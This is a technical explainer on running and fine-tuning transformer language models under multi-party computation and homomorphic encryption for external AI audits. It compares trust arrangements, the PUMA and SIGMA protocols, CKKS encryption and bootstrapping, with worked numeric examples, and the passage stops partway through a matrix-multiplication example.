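# Running and fine-tuning transformers on hidden weights: multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption for AI audits

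## What an audit has to hide, and from whom

Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption are cryptographic techniques that let a party compute on data it cannot read. Researchers have applied both to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, mostly to let cloud customers keep their prompts from the company that runs the model. In an audit, the same techniques could in principle hide the developer's weights (the learned numbers that define the model) from an outside auditor, and the auditor's test material from the developer.

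Suppose an auditor has written several hundred questions about handling dangerous pathogens and wants to know how many of them an unreleased model can answer. The developer will not send the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, such as by training away its refusals. The auditor also has reasons to keep the questions secret. Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that a government may withhold such a dataset on national-security grounds, and that a private audit firm may regard its prompts as intellectual property. A developer that has seen the questions can also train its next model on them, which Beers and Toner call "teaching to the test". This is a bigger concern when audits recur, because questions the developer has already read may be a poor test a year later.

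From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor for an annual compliance audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive said his company would do the same, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

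### The ordinary ways to test someone else's model

In most outside testing, the auditor sends prompts to the developer's servers through a query interface and gets answers back, much as a customer does. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release) since GPT-4. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so an ordinary interface already provides the "model privacy" that some cryptographic papers list among their achievements, apart from whatever a determined user can infer about the weights from the answers. But the auditor's prompts are exposed to the developer, whose servers have to read each one to answer it, and nothing technical stops the developer from keeping a copy.

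With a fine-tuning interface, the auditor uploads training examples, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the auditor queries that copy. Auditors want this because a little training sometimes brings out abilities that prompting alone misses. The weights are as well hidden as before, but the developer can now also read the auditor's training examples, not just its questions.

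If the developer hands over the weights, the auditor's material never leaves the auditor's machines, and the auditor can train the model or inspect its internal values without asking permission. But the developer then depends on the auditor's honesty and computer security, and it cannot recall a stolen copy.

Embedded evaluators avoid the transfer by working where the weights are kept. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's version, announced in November, gives four organisations access to some internal models, training processes and staff. Safety researchers complained that the scopes were narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal chat, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI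 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even so, no protocol for running a model can supply this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as resting on deep, secure access to non-public information, and much of that information is not in the weights. Embedding is a poor fit for the pathogen questions, though, because the company can presumably access a test that runs on its hardware.

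The remaining option is the enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. An enclave can hide both the weights and the questions. The developer and the auditor each send theirs in encrypted form, and the processor issues a certificate stating which code it ran. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, using a public model and public questions as stand-ins. In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) regard enclaves as the technology that makes confidential inference possible at large scale today.

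The drawback of trusted hardware is that both parties must trust the chip's maker and trust that the chip does not leak secrets through side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory access. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a cryptographers' term for a critical survey), Yaluhin (2026) found that every trusted-hardware scheme surveyed ignored the side channels to which it was most exposed. If one party keeps the machine in its own building, that party is also in the best position to attack it.

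### What cryptography adds

Cryptography hides the auditor's material, which a query interface does not, and it removes an enclave's need to trust hardware with the other party's secrets. Its main drawback is speed. In another survey titled *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) put encrypted inference at roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference for the homomorphic systems they studied, so one second of computing would take nearly three hours.

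Without additional mechanisms, neither technique proves which model answered. A developer that computes on encrypted questions can load a safer model than the one it sells, and the auditor will decrypt well-formed answers from the wrong model. Hiding the questions does stop the developer from picking out the pathogen questions and handling them differently. But the developer can still swap the model for the whole session, and a session of encrypted queries is easy to recognise as an audit. Enclave evaluations can have a similar gap. Beers and Toner mention safeguards against switching models only as something future set-ups could include.

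Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts, one for each party, that reveal the number only when combined. To share the number 7 between two parties, we pick a random $r$, give $r$ to one party and $7-r$ to the other, and do the arithmetic modulo some large number so that each part alone looks like noise. Multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of protocols, many built on such shares, that let several parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the agreed output. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a party without the key add and multiply encrypted numbers, but only the holder of the key can read the result. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) sets no fixed limit on the length of the computation.

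Any security claim for these tools assumes something about how the parties will behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. A malicious party may also deviate from it, for example by sending false values to make the other side reveal something. Semi-honesty is a fairly natural assumption for a cloud company with a reputation to protect. It is less natural in an audit, because the developer has a stake in the result and there would be less need for an auditor if the developer could simply be trusted to follow procedure. A semi-honest protocol may still be worth having where contracts and the threat of penalties keep the parties in line, but some of its guarantees then depend on legal enforcement, and the auditor should know which ones.

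### What happens inside a transformer layer

A transformer begins by cutting the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looking up a vector of numbers for each one in an embedding table. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 32 such layers. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row per token, after a normalisation step that keeps the numbers in a steady range. Leaving aside the division of attention into parallel "heads", a layer computes

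$$Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V$$

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V\,W_O$$

where $d$ is the length of each row of $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each token is to each other token, softmax turns every row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and the multiplication by $V$ mixes the tokens in those proportions. The layer adds $A$ to its running values, normalises again to get $X'$, and applies a feed-forward block:

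$$F = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(X'W_{\text{gate}})\odot X'W_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The layer also adds $F$ to its running values and passes the result to the next layer.

Every $W$ in these formulas is a matrix of weights. Everything else is an activation, an intermediate value that depends on both the weights and the prompt. Multiplying by $W$ therefore combines the developer's secret with something derived from the auditor's secret, while $QK^{\top}$, the product of the softmax output with $V$, and the $\odot$ step multiply activations by activations. The non-linear functions, softmax, SiLU and normalisation, need exponentials, divisions and inverse square roots, which can't be computed directly on shares or under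 homomorphic encryption.

How much computation each step takes depends on who can see what. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Themis in which the server holds the weights unencrypted. Each multiplication by a weight matrix therefore combines plain numbers with encrypted ones, and only the products between activations require multiplying two encrypted values, which takes more computation. If the weights were encrypted too, multiplying by them would also require this heavier operation.

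### Four ways to divide the secrets

There are four main ways to place weights and questions. The developer can usually infer a question from its answer, so the outputs need the same protection from the developer as the inputs.

| Arrangement | Weights | Auditor's inputs | Intermediate values | Outputs | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | Developer, unencrypted | Auditor; developer has only an encrypted copy | Developer, encrypted under the auditor's key | Auditor alone can decrypt | Auditor trusts the developer to run the agreed model |
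| Two-party | Developer | Auditor | One share each | Auditor, once the developer sends its share | Each trusts the other to follow the protocol, unless the protocol withstands malicious parties |
| Shared-operator | Developer; operators have shares | Auditor; operators have shares | Operators, as shares | Auditor, who combines the operators' shares | Both trust the operators not to collude; the auditor trusts the developer to share the right weights |
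| Auditor-hosted | Developer; auditor has only an encrypted copy | Auditor, unencrypted | Auditor, encrypted under the developer's key | Auditor, encrypted until the developer helps to decrypt | Developer trusts the auditor's decryption requests; auditor trusts the developer to encrypt the right weights |

The developer-hosted arrangement is the most like a query interface. The auditor encrypts its questions, the developer runs the model on them with unencrypted weights, and the auditor decrypts the results. The weights stay with the developer, so it takes on little new risk, although it can no longer see what the auditor is asking.

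In the two-party arrangement, the developer and auditor run an interactive protocol together, so the auditor has to keep a machine online for the whole computation. Fan and colleagues identify the volume of communication and the constant interaction as the main burdens of deploying such systems.

The shared-operator arrangement moves the work to two or three operators, who each receive shares of the weights and of the questions. The operators might be a public agency and a university, or the developer, the auditor and a third party. If enough of them pool their shares, they can recover both the weights and the questions. A developer worried about theft has to decide whether it can accept the risk that operators secretly collude or that someone breaks into several of them at once.

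In an auditor-hosted test, unlike the others, the developer cannot swap models halfway through, because the auditor receives one encrypted copy of the weights and can use it for every question. The developer could still have encrypted the wrong model at the start. The arithmetic is unfavourable, however, because nearly every multiplication in the network is between two encrypted values. The auditor's inputs are unencrypted, but the first multiplication combines them with encrypted weights, and every activation from then on is encrypted too.

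Decryption is also awkward, because the auditor needs the developer's key to read an answer. To hide the answer from the developer, the auditor can add a random number to the encrypted answer before the developer decrypts it, then subtract the number afterwards. But the developer then cannot tell an answer from a piece of the model, so a malicious auditor could have it decrypt the weights.

### Reading "private inference" papers for an audit

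The term "private inference" covers different protections in different papers. Andreoletti and colleagues call inference private if only the client can read the prompt and the answer. That is a strong requirement for a customer, but it places no condition on the weights, so a client could satisfy it by downloading the whole model and running it at home. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey protocols designed to protect both sensitive data and model parameters, under assumptions that vary by protocol.

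In Themis, Fan and colleagues protect the prompt and everything derived from it against a semi-honest server, but they treat the architecture, the weights and the length of the prompt as public. A developer could run most of the same design on secret weights, since the weights stay on the server. However, the client looks up the embedding vectors itself before encrypting them, so an auditor would need a copy of the embedding table, which in Llama-3-8B holds about half a billion of the eight billion weights. The developer would have to disclose that table or do the lookup under encryption, which would take more computation. Fan and colleagues also make no claim about what the returned ciphertext might reveal about the rest of the weights, because they assume the weights are public.

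An auditor also needs to know whether the encrypted model is the same as the deployed one. Many systems gain speed by replacing softmax or other functions with something easier to compute and then retraining. A cloud customer may be content with the retrained model if it answers about as well, but an auditor who tests its safety would still need someone to show that the deployed model behaves the same way. Other systems leave part of the prompt unencrypted, which could suit an audit where the instructions are standard and only the question is secret. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed ran standard, unmodified language models while keeping the entire prompt encrypted.

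## Computing on secret shares

The two-party and shared-operator arrangements both compute on secret shares, so the parties need a way to add and multiply numbers that none of them can see.

### Adding and multiplying

Shares are whole numbers modulo $2^k$, so counting returns to zero after $2^k-1$. Real systems use a $k$ of roughly 40 to 64. With $k=6$, the numbers run from 0 to 63, small enough for us to follow the arithmetic by hand.

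Suppose the auditor's secret input is $x=7$ and the developer's secret weight is $w=5$. The auditor splits 7 into 50 and 21, which add up to 71, or 7 modulo 64. It keeps 50 and sends 21 to the developer. The developer splits 5 into 30 and 39, keeps 39 and sends 30 to the auditor. Each party now has one share of each secret, and the share it received was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 63.

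The parties can add two shared numbers without communicating. The auditor adds its own two shares and gets $50+30=80$, which is 16 modulo 64, and the developer gets $21+39=60$. These results are shares of the correct sum, because $16+60=76$, which is 12 modulo 64. Multiplying a shared number by a public constant needs no communication either, since each party multiplies its own share by the constant.

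Multiplying two shared numbers is harder because, if we write each secret as a sum of shares and expand the product, two of the four terms combine a share only the auditor has with a share only the developer has. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991. A triple consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c=ab$. The parties receive shares of all three before the computation starts, and neither knows the numbers themselves.

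To multiply, the parties subtract shares to get $e=x-a$ and $f=w-b$, then open both results, meaning that they send each other their shares and add them up. Since $x=a+e$ and $w=b+f$,

$$xw=(a+e)(b+f)=c+eb+fa+ef.$$

The parties now know $e$ and $f$, so each term on the right is a public number, a shared number, or a shared number times a public one. They can compute all of it without sending anything further. With $a=3$, $b=4$ and $c=12$, the parties hold these values:

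| Value | Auditor's share | Developer's share | Sum modulo 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| $w$ | 30 | 39 | 5 |
| $a$ | 12 | 55 | 3 |
| $b$ | 41 | 27 | 4 |
| $c$ | 60 | 16 | 12 |
| $e=x-a$ | 38 | 30 | 4 |
| $f=w-b$ | 53 | 12 | 1 |
| $xw$ | 48 | 51 | 35 |

For the last row, the auditor computes $60+4\cdot 41+1\cdot 12+4\cdot 1=240$, which is 48 modulo 64. The developer computes $16+4\cdot 27+1\cdot 55=179$, which is 51. Only the auditor adds the $ef$ term, because it would count twice if both did. The formula gives the same answer on the unshared numbers, $12+16+3+4=35$.

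Opening $e$ does not reveal $x$, because $a$ is equally likely to be any of the 64 values and so $e$ is too. Each $a$ can safely hide only one input, because if the parties reused it, the difference between the two opened values would equal the difference between the two inputs.

The method extends to whole matrices. For activations $X$ and weights $W$, the triple is a pair of random matrices $A$ and $B$ with $C=AB$. The parties open $E=X-A$ and $F=W-B$ and compute

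$$XW=C+EB+AF+EF.$$

This saves a great deal of communication. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each token's vector has 4,096 entries, so multiplying 128 tokens by one 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix takes about 2.1 billion products. With a triple for each product, the parties would open two numbers per product, or about 4.3 billion in total. With a matrix triple, they open about 17 million, nearly all of them in $F$. Because the weights stay the same from one question to the next, the parties can keep $B$ and $F$ and replace only $A$ and $C$. They then open only about half a million numbers for each later multiplication by that matrix.

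### Fractions and truncation

Shares are whole numbers, so systems convert fractional weights and activations to fixed-point numbers. They multiply each real number by $2^f$ and round, which leaves $f$ bits for the fraction. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses 64-bit numbers with 18 fraction bits. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) uses 12 fraction bits, and 48 bits in total for its largest models.

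Multiplying two numbers with $f$ fraction bits gives a product with $2f$. With $f=4$, we store 1.5 as 24 and 2.25 as 36. Their product, 864, represents 3.375 with eight fraction bits, so we drop the last four bits to get 54, which represents the same value with four fraction bits. If PUMA skipped this truncation, the result of three multiplications in a row would need 72 fraction bits, more than fit in a 64-bit number.

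Dropping bits is easy on an ordinary number but not on a shared one. Suppose the parties hold 20 as the shares 50 and 34, modulo 64, and want to drop two bits, which means dividing by four. If each party does this to its own share, they get 12 and 8, which add up to 20 instead of 5. The error arises because the original shares add up to more than 64, which neither party can tell from its own share.

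In a popular shortcut, one party negates its share, drops the bits and negates the result. In this example it gives 12 and 57, which add up to 5 modulo 64. The shortcut occasionally fails, and the error is then very large. Gupta and colleagues warn that recent work has shown such local truncations to be insecure. They name CrypTen, an older framework for machine learning on shares, as one of many systems that rely on them. Their system, SIGMA, truncates with an interactive protocol that takes more work but returns the exact result.

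### Why comparisons are slow

A transformer's non-linear functions need comparisons. Softmax first finds the largest number in each row for numerical stability, and protocols for functions such as SiLU check which part of the curve an input lies on.

To test whether $x<y$, the parties compute shares of $x-y$ and check whether it is negative, which depends only on its top bit. But the top bit of a sum depends on every lower bit of the numbers being added. The shares 50 and 21 from before are 110010 and 010101 in binary. Their top bits, 1 and 0, add up to 1, but the remaining bits, worth 18 and 21, add up to 39 and carry another 1 into the top place, so the top bit of the sum is 0.

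The parties therefore have to compute the carry without showing each other their shares. They split each bit into shares and run an addition circuit like the one in an ordinary processor. Exclusive-or on shared bits is like addition and needs no messages. A logical AND is a multiplication, so it needs a triple and a round of communication, in which each party sends a message and waits for the other's. Passing the carry along one bit at a time would take about 63 rounds for 64-bit numbers. A circuit that merges neighbouring groups of bits in a tree takes about six rounds but uses more AND operations.

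The rounds add up over a whole model. Finding the largest of 128 numbers takes 127 comparisons, arranged in seven stages like a knockout tournament. Each stage takes six rounds, for a total of 42, though all the rows in a layer can share them. If a message takes 30 milliseconds to arrive, the parties wait about 1.3 seconds per layer, or 40 seconds over 32 layers, not counting the time to compute the exponentials.

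The number of operations is also large. Gupta and colleagues count 45 million SiLU evaluations, 131,072 softmax rows and 8,192 inverse square roots when Llama-2-7B processes 128 tokens. In ordinary computing, matrix multiplications take most of the running time. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that on shares, a matrix multiplication needs one round of interaction and the non-linear functions take most of the running time.

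The two main ways to cut these costs both rely on someone outside the original pair, either a third operator or a dealer who prepares keys beforehand.

### Three operators with replicated shares

PUMA uses replicated secret sharing, which splits each secret $x$ into three parts, $x=x_0+x_1+x_2$, and gives two of the parts to each of three operators. Operator 0 holds $x_0$ and $x_1$, operator 1 holds $x_1$ and $x_2$, and operator 2 holds $x_2$ and $x_0$. A single operator learns nothing about $x$ because it is missing one part, but any two operators can recover $x$ by combining their parts.

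The overlap makes multiplication cheap. The product of two shared numbers expands into nine terms of the form $x_iw_j$, and for every one of them some operator already holds both factors. Operator 0, for instance, computes

$$z_0=x_0w_0+x_1w_0+x_0w_1,$$

and the other two do the same with their own parts. If 7 is split as 20, 30 and 21, and 5 as 11, 40 and 18, the operators get 6, 20 and 9 modulo 64, which add up to 35. Each operator then adds a random mask, chosen so that the three masks cancel out, and sends its result to a neighbour. Everyone again holds two parts out of three, ready for the next step.

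This takes one message per operator and no Beaver triple. For a matrix product, each operator can add up its terms before sending anything, so it sends one number per entry of the result. In the 128-token multiplication described earlier, each operator sends about half a million numbers, and the operators don't need to open a masked copy of the weights.

PUMA also does the embedding lookup on shares. The operators compare the hidden token number with every entry in the vocabulary, which gives a shared list of zeros with a single 1. They then multiply that list by the shared embedding table. The auditor therefore doesn't need its own copy of the table, as it would with Themis. The extra comparisons slow PUMA down as texts get longer.

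Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on three Alibaba Cloud servers, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory. The round trip between servers took 0.1 milliseconds, and they report the bandwidth as "20GB", presumably 20 gigabits per second. With an eight-token prompt, producing one token took 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of communication. Producing two took 365 seconds and 3.9 GB, so the second token accounts for about 164 seconds and 2.1 GB. With a four-token prompt, the first token took 122 seconds, so prompt length affects the time, and both prompts were very short for a test question.

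These figures cannot include sending the weights to the operators. Each operator stores two 8-byte parts of every weight, or about 112 GB for seven billion weights, far more than the 1.8 GB reported. The developer would have to send these parts only once per audit, so the transfer matters less than the time per token.

PUMA runs the original model without retraining, which helps an auditor who wants to test the deployed model. Dong and colleagues found that smaller models scored within 0.011 of their results under ordinary computation on three language-understanding tests. For LLaMA-7B, they report that PUMA produced the same tokens as the unprotected model and give an example, which is weaker evidence than a benchmark score.

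### Single-use keys from a dealer

SIGMA uses two computing parties and a dealer, who prepares random material beforehand. Such a dealer can supply Beaver triples, but SIGMA's dealer also speeds up comparisons through function secret sharing. The dealer splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals the function on its own. Each party applies its key to the same public input, and the two results add up to the function's value.

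The public input is a secret with a mask added. Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer has chosen the mask 50, so both parties see 57. They want to know whether the secret is negative. The dealer, who knows the mask, writes out the result of "subtract 50, then test the sign" for all 64 possible inputs. It splits each result into two shares and gives each party one column of shares. Each party looks up entry 57 in its column to get its share of the answer, without sending a message.

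That works for 64 entries, but SIGMA uses numbers of up to 51 bits, and a table of $2^{51}$ entries is too large to write out. Function secret sharing compresses the table into a short key from which each party can recompute the entries it needs. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, a key for testing whether a 50-bit input equals a secret value takes about 725 bytes.

The dealer also builds a fresh mask into each function's output. When the parties exchange their shares of the result, they see only another masked number, which they use as the public input to the next step. A comparison then needs one exchange instead of six or more.

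The drawback is that the keys take up a lot of space in total, because each key, like a Beaver triple, works only once. In SIGMA's version for ordinary processors, each SiLU evaluation uses about 1.5 KB of key, so the 45 million evaluations for a 128-token prompt need around 66 GB. The version for graphics processors (GPUs) has somewhat smaller keys.

Gupta and colleagues tested SIGMA on two machines, each with an A6000 GPU and a terabyte of memory, connected by a 9.4-gigabit-per-second local link with a ping of 0.05 milliseconds. The table compares their results with PUMA's.

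| | PUMA, LLaMA-7B | SIGMA, Llama-2-7B | SIGMA, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes | Three operators | Two parties, after a dealer | Two parties, after a dealer |
| Prompt length | 8 tokens | 128 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Time for one forward pass | 200 s | 23 s | 38 s |
| Communication | 1.8 GB | 12.1 GB | 18.9 GB |
| Keys for each prompt | None | 255 GB | 419 GB |
| Time to generate and send the keys | None | 238 s | 397 s |

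SIGMA's times of 23 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model and 38 seconds for the 13-billion-weight model exclude key generation and transfer. With those included, one pass takes about 4.3 and 7.2 minutes, respectively. Gupta and colleagues report that an unprotected pass through the smaller model takes 0.37 seconds, so SIGMA is about 60 times slower in the online phase alone and about 700 times slower in total. (Their own figure is 73 times, based on an online time of 27 seconds that does not match their main results.) SIGMA barely reduced accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the larger model scored 72.99% with it and 73.14% without it.

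The keys do not depend on the question, so leaving them out is defensible if the dealer can send them well in advance. They would still be a burden in an audit. Suppose the auditor has 300 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each and needs one forward pass per question. On the 13-billion-weight model, the parties would use up about 126 terabytes of keys. Running the questions one after another would take three hours of online computing and another 33 hours to generate and send the keys. Longer answers would need more passes, with new keys for each.

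Over a slower network, with a bandwidth of 305 megabits per second and a 60-millisecond ping, the online phase took 5.7 minutes for the smaller model and 8.3 minutes for the larger. Sending 419 GB of keys over that network would take about three hours per question, so the dealer would do better to deliver them on hard drives.

SIGMA is faster in the table, but the two tests differ in hardware, prompt length and whom the parties have to trust, so their speeds can't be compared directly. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among 62 published systems and found only one pair whose results were directly comparable. They also found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, the size that SIGMA reached in 2024.

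Later systems have mostly refined these methods. SHAFT (2025) has a softmax protocol whose number of rounds does not grow with the length of the row. Das and colleagues also list it among the systems that need a non-colluding helper. FuseFSS (2026) aims to reduce the overhead of the keys. It replaces hand-designed protocols for each non-linear function with a compiler that turns each function into one packed comparison and one table lookup. A third-party summary, Paper Notes' *FuseFSS*, reports that it runs 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA and uses 9 to 16% less online communication on BERT and GPT models. Gains of that size would not change which audits are practical.

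### Who could be trusted not to collude

PUMA is secure only if no two operators combine their shares, and SIGMA only if the dealer does not help either party. Cryptographers call this the non-collusion assumption.

Under this assumption, whom the developer and the auditor must trust depends on who the three operators are. If three outside organisations run PUMA, the developer and the auditor can go offline after sending their shares, but any two of the organisations could collude against them. Dong and colleagues note that the model's owner and the client can also be operators. In an audit, that would leave only one outside operator, who could help the auditor get the weights or help the developer read the questions.

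SIGMA's dealer is in a similar position but has less to do. It never receives shares of the weights or the questions, and it can leave once it has delivered the keys. But it knows the masks, and by passing them on it could let the auditor unmask the weights or the developer unmask the questions.

So the parties need an outsider that both accept, and many obvious candidates may favor one side. The auditor has reason to distrust a cloud company that hosts the developer's models or has invested in the developer. If a government agency wrote the pathogen questions, the developer may not see another agency of the same government as independent. A rival developer is unlikely to help the company under test, but that company would probably refuse to let a rival hold shares of its weights. A university or standards body with no stake in the result is more plausible, provided it can protect its machines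 against a well-funded thief.

The computers also have to be independent. The PUMA experiment ran on three servers rented from one cloud company, which is reasonable for a benchmark but in an audit would give a single firm all the shares. The operators would need separate premises and administrators, and preferably no common software supplier who could put the same back door into every machine.

This conflicts with speed. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so PUMA's round-trip time of 0.1 milliseconds means that its servers were at most about 10 kilometres apart. SIGMA's two machines were closer still. Organisations that keep their machines in their own buildings would usually have slower links, so the published times would be too optimistic for them.

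Two operators who keep their shares of the weights can also collude by combining them years after the audit, and nothing in the protocol would alert the developer. A contract can require everyone to delete their shares and masks, but the developer would have to rely on inspections to confirm that they did.

Even honest operators learn how many layers the model has and how large each matrix is, because they need this information to carry out the computation. Das and colleagues point out that "model privacy" in these papers usually covers the weights but not the architecture. A developer that regards its architecture as a trade secret would have to disclose it to every operator, or to the auditor in a two-party protocol.

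PUMA and SIGMA also assume semi-honest parties, as do 55 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but may try to learn from the data they see. An operator that sends false values could therefore break these systems' guarantees without colluding with anyone.

The developer and the auditor can do without the outside dealer by generating the triples or keys themselves with another two-party protocol. Neither then has to trust a third organisation, but they have to do the dealer's work.

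## Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, one party can do the whole computation alone, so it needs no dealer and no constant exchange of messages. In the developer-hosted arrangement, the auditor sends an encrypted question once and waits for an encrypted result. Most systems that run transformers this way use CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. CKKS suits neural networks because it works on long vectors of real numbers and tolerates small errors.

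### Encrypting a vector

CKKS first encodes a vector as a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. A typical polynomial has 65,536 coefficients and stores 32,768 real numbers, each in its own slot. The number in a slot is the polynomial's value at a point assigned to that slot, divided by a scaling factor that limits rounding error. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so a single operation acts on all 32,768 slots.

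The secret key is another polynomial, $s$, whose coefficients are all $-1$, 0 or 1. To encrypt an encoded message $m$, we pick a random polynomial $a$ and a small random error $e$, and compute

$$b=-a\cdot s+m+e \pmod Q.$$

The ciphertext is the pair $(a,b)$. Whoever has the key can compute $b+a\cdot s$, which equals $m+e$.

We can show how this works with ordinary numbers in place of polynomials. Let the modulus $Q$ be 1,000,000, the key 7 and the scaling factor 100. To encrypt 1.5, we store it as 150 and pick $a=412{,}345$ and an error $e=1$. Since $7\cdot 412{,}345$ is 886,415 modulo 1,000,000, we get $b=-886{,}415+150+1$, which is 113,736 modulo 1,000,000. Decryption gives 151, which we read as 1.51. CKKS never removes the error and treats it like a rounding error.

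The error also makes the scheme secure. Without it, anyone who knew what a few ciphertexts contained could find $s$ by solving linear equations. CKKS is secure only under the ring learning with errors assumption, which says that no feasible computation can distinguish pairs of the form $(a,-a\cdot s+e)$ from pairs of random polynomials. If that holds, $b$ looks random and hides the message. Nobody has proved the assumption, so confidence in it comes from many failed attempts to break it.

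A larger modulus allows longer computations but weakens the encryption unless the polynomials also get longer. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a 1,763-bit modulus. These settings provide 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack would take about $2^{128}$ steps.

Ciphertexts are therefore large. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a ciphertext modulus of up to 1,446 bits, which makes a full-size ciphertext about 24 MB. The 32,768 numbers inside it would take 64 KB in an ordinary 16-bit format. A 128-token prompt to Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 numbers per token, fills 16 ciphertexts, which take up at most about 380 MB.

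### Multiplication and levels

To add two encrypted vectors, we add their ciphertexts. To multiply an encrypted number by a known weight, we multiply both halves of the ciphertext by the weight. In the small example, we store a weight of 2.25 as 225, and the ciphertext (412,345, 113,736) becomes (777,625, 590,600). This decrypts to 33,975, which represents 3.3975 because the scaling factor is now $100\cdot 100$. The exact answer is 3.375.

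Rescaling brings the factor back to 100. We divide both halves of the ciphertext, and the modulus, by 100 and round. The result is (7,776, 5,906) modulo 10,000, which decrypts to 338, or 3.38. Truncation on secret shares serves the same purpose, but rescaling also shrinks the modulus, here from 1,000,000 to 10,000. If we multiplied by 2.25 again, the product would be about 76,000, which is too large for the new modulus. A ciphertext's level is the number of successive multiplications it can still support.

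Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work. If we write each message as $b+as$ and expand the product, we get

$$(b+as)(b'+a's)=bb'+(ab'+a'b)s+aa's^2.$$

The $s^2$ term gives the ciphertext a third part. To get back to two parts, the computing party uses an evaluation key, which contains an encrypted copy of $s^2$ made by the owner of the secret key. This step, called key switching, is among the slowest operations in CKKS.

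Rotation shifts every number by the same number of slots. We replace the polynomial's variable $X$ with a power of $X$, which rearranges the slots but also changes the key that decrypts the ciphertext. Another key switch restores the original key, using an evaluation key specific to that rotation distance. Jayashankar and colleagues put the evaluation keys for a machine-learning program at 10 to 50 GB in total. An auditor would send them once and use them for all its questions, whereas SIGMA needs 255 GB of new keys for every prompt to a model of similar size.

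### Bootstrapping

A transformer has far more successive multiplications than any practical modulus allows. Bootstrapping gives a worn-out ciphertext a large modulus again, without decrypting it.

In the small example, we treat (7,776, 5,906) as a ciphertext modulo 1,000,000. It decrypts to $5{,}906+7\cdot 7{,}776=60{,}338$ instead of 338. The surplus, 60,000, is a multiple of the old modulus, 10,000, but the computing party can't tell which multiple without the secret key. It has to find the remainder after division by 10,000 while the number is still encrypted, and CKKS has no operation for that.

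A sine wave that repeats every 10,000 is a good substitute. It has the same height at 60,338 as at 338, and close to zero it is nearly a straight line:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{2\pi}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 60{,}338}{10{,}000}\right)\approx 335.$$

Real systems approximate the sine with a polynomial and keep the message much smaller than the old modulus to reduce the error. They also need a large linear transformation before evaluating this polynomial and another afterward, because the surplus is in the coefficients of the plaintext polynomial and CKKS operates on slots.

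Bootstrapping itself requires multiplications, so it uses up many of the levels it restores. *Cachemir* allows 15 levels for bootstrapping and 13 for everything else. Jayashankar and colleagues' bootstrap took 19.5 milliseconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Their program for a 128-token prompt to Llama-3-8B needs 5,890 bootstraps. At that speed, the bootstraps would take 115 seconds, about a third of the 370 seconds for the whole prompt.

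### Multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate whole vectors, so it has no direct way to multiply a matrix by a vector. The diagonal method builds the product from these three operations. For a square matrix $W$ with $n$ rows,

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathrm{diag}_i(W)\odot\mathrm{rot}_i(x).$$

Here $\mathrm{rot}_i(x)$ is $x$ shifted left by $i$ places, with the numbers that fall off the front returning at the end. The diagonal $\mathrm{diag}_i(W)$ starts at entry $i$ of the first row and moves one step down and one to the right each time, wrapping round at the edge. Take

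$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&3\\1&0&2&1\\0&3&1&2\\1&2&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

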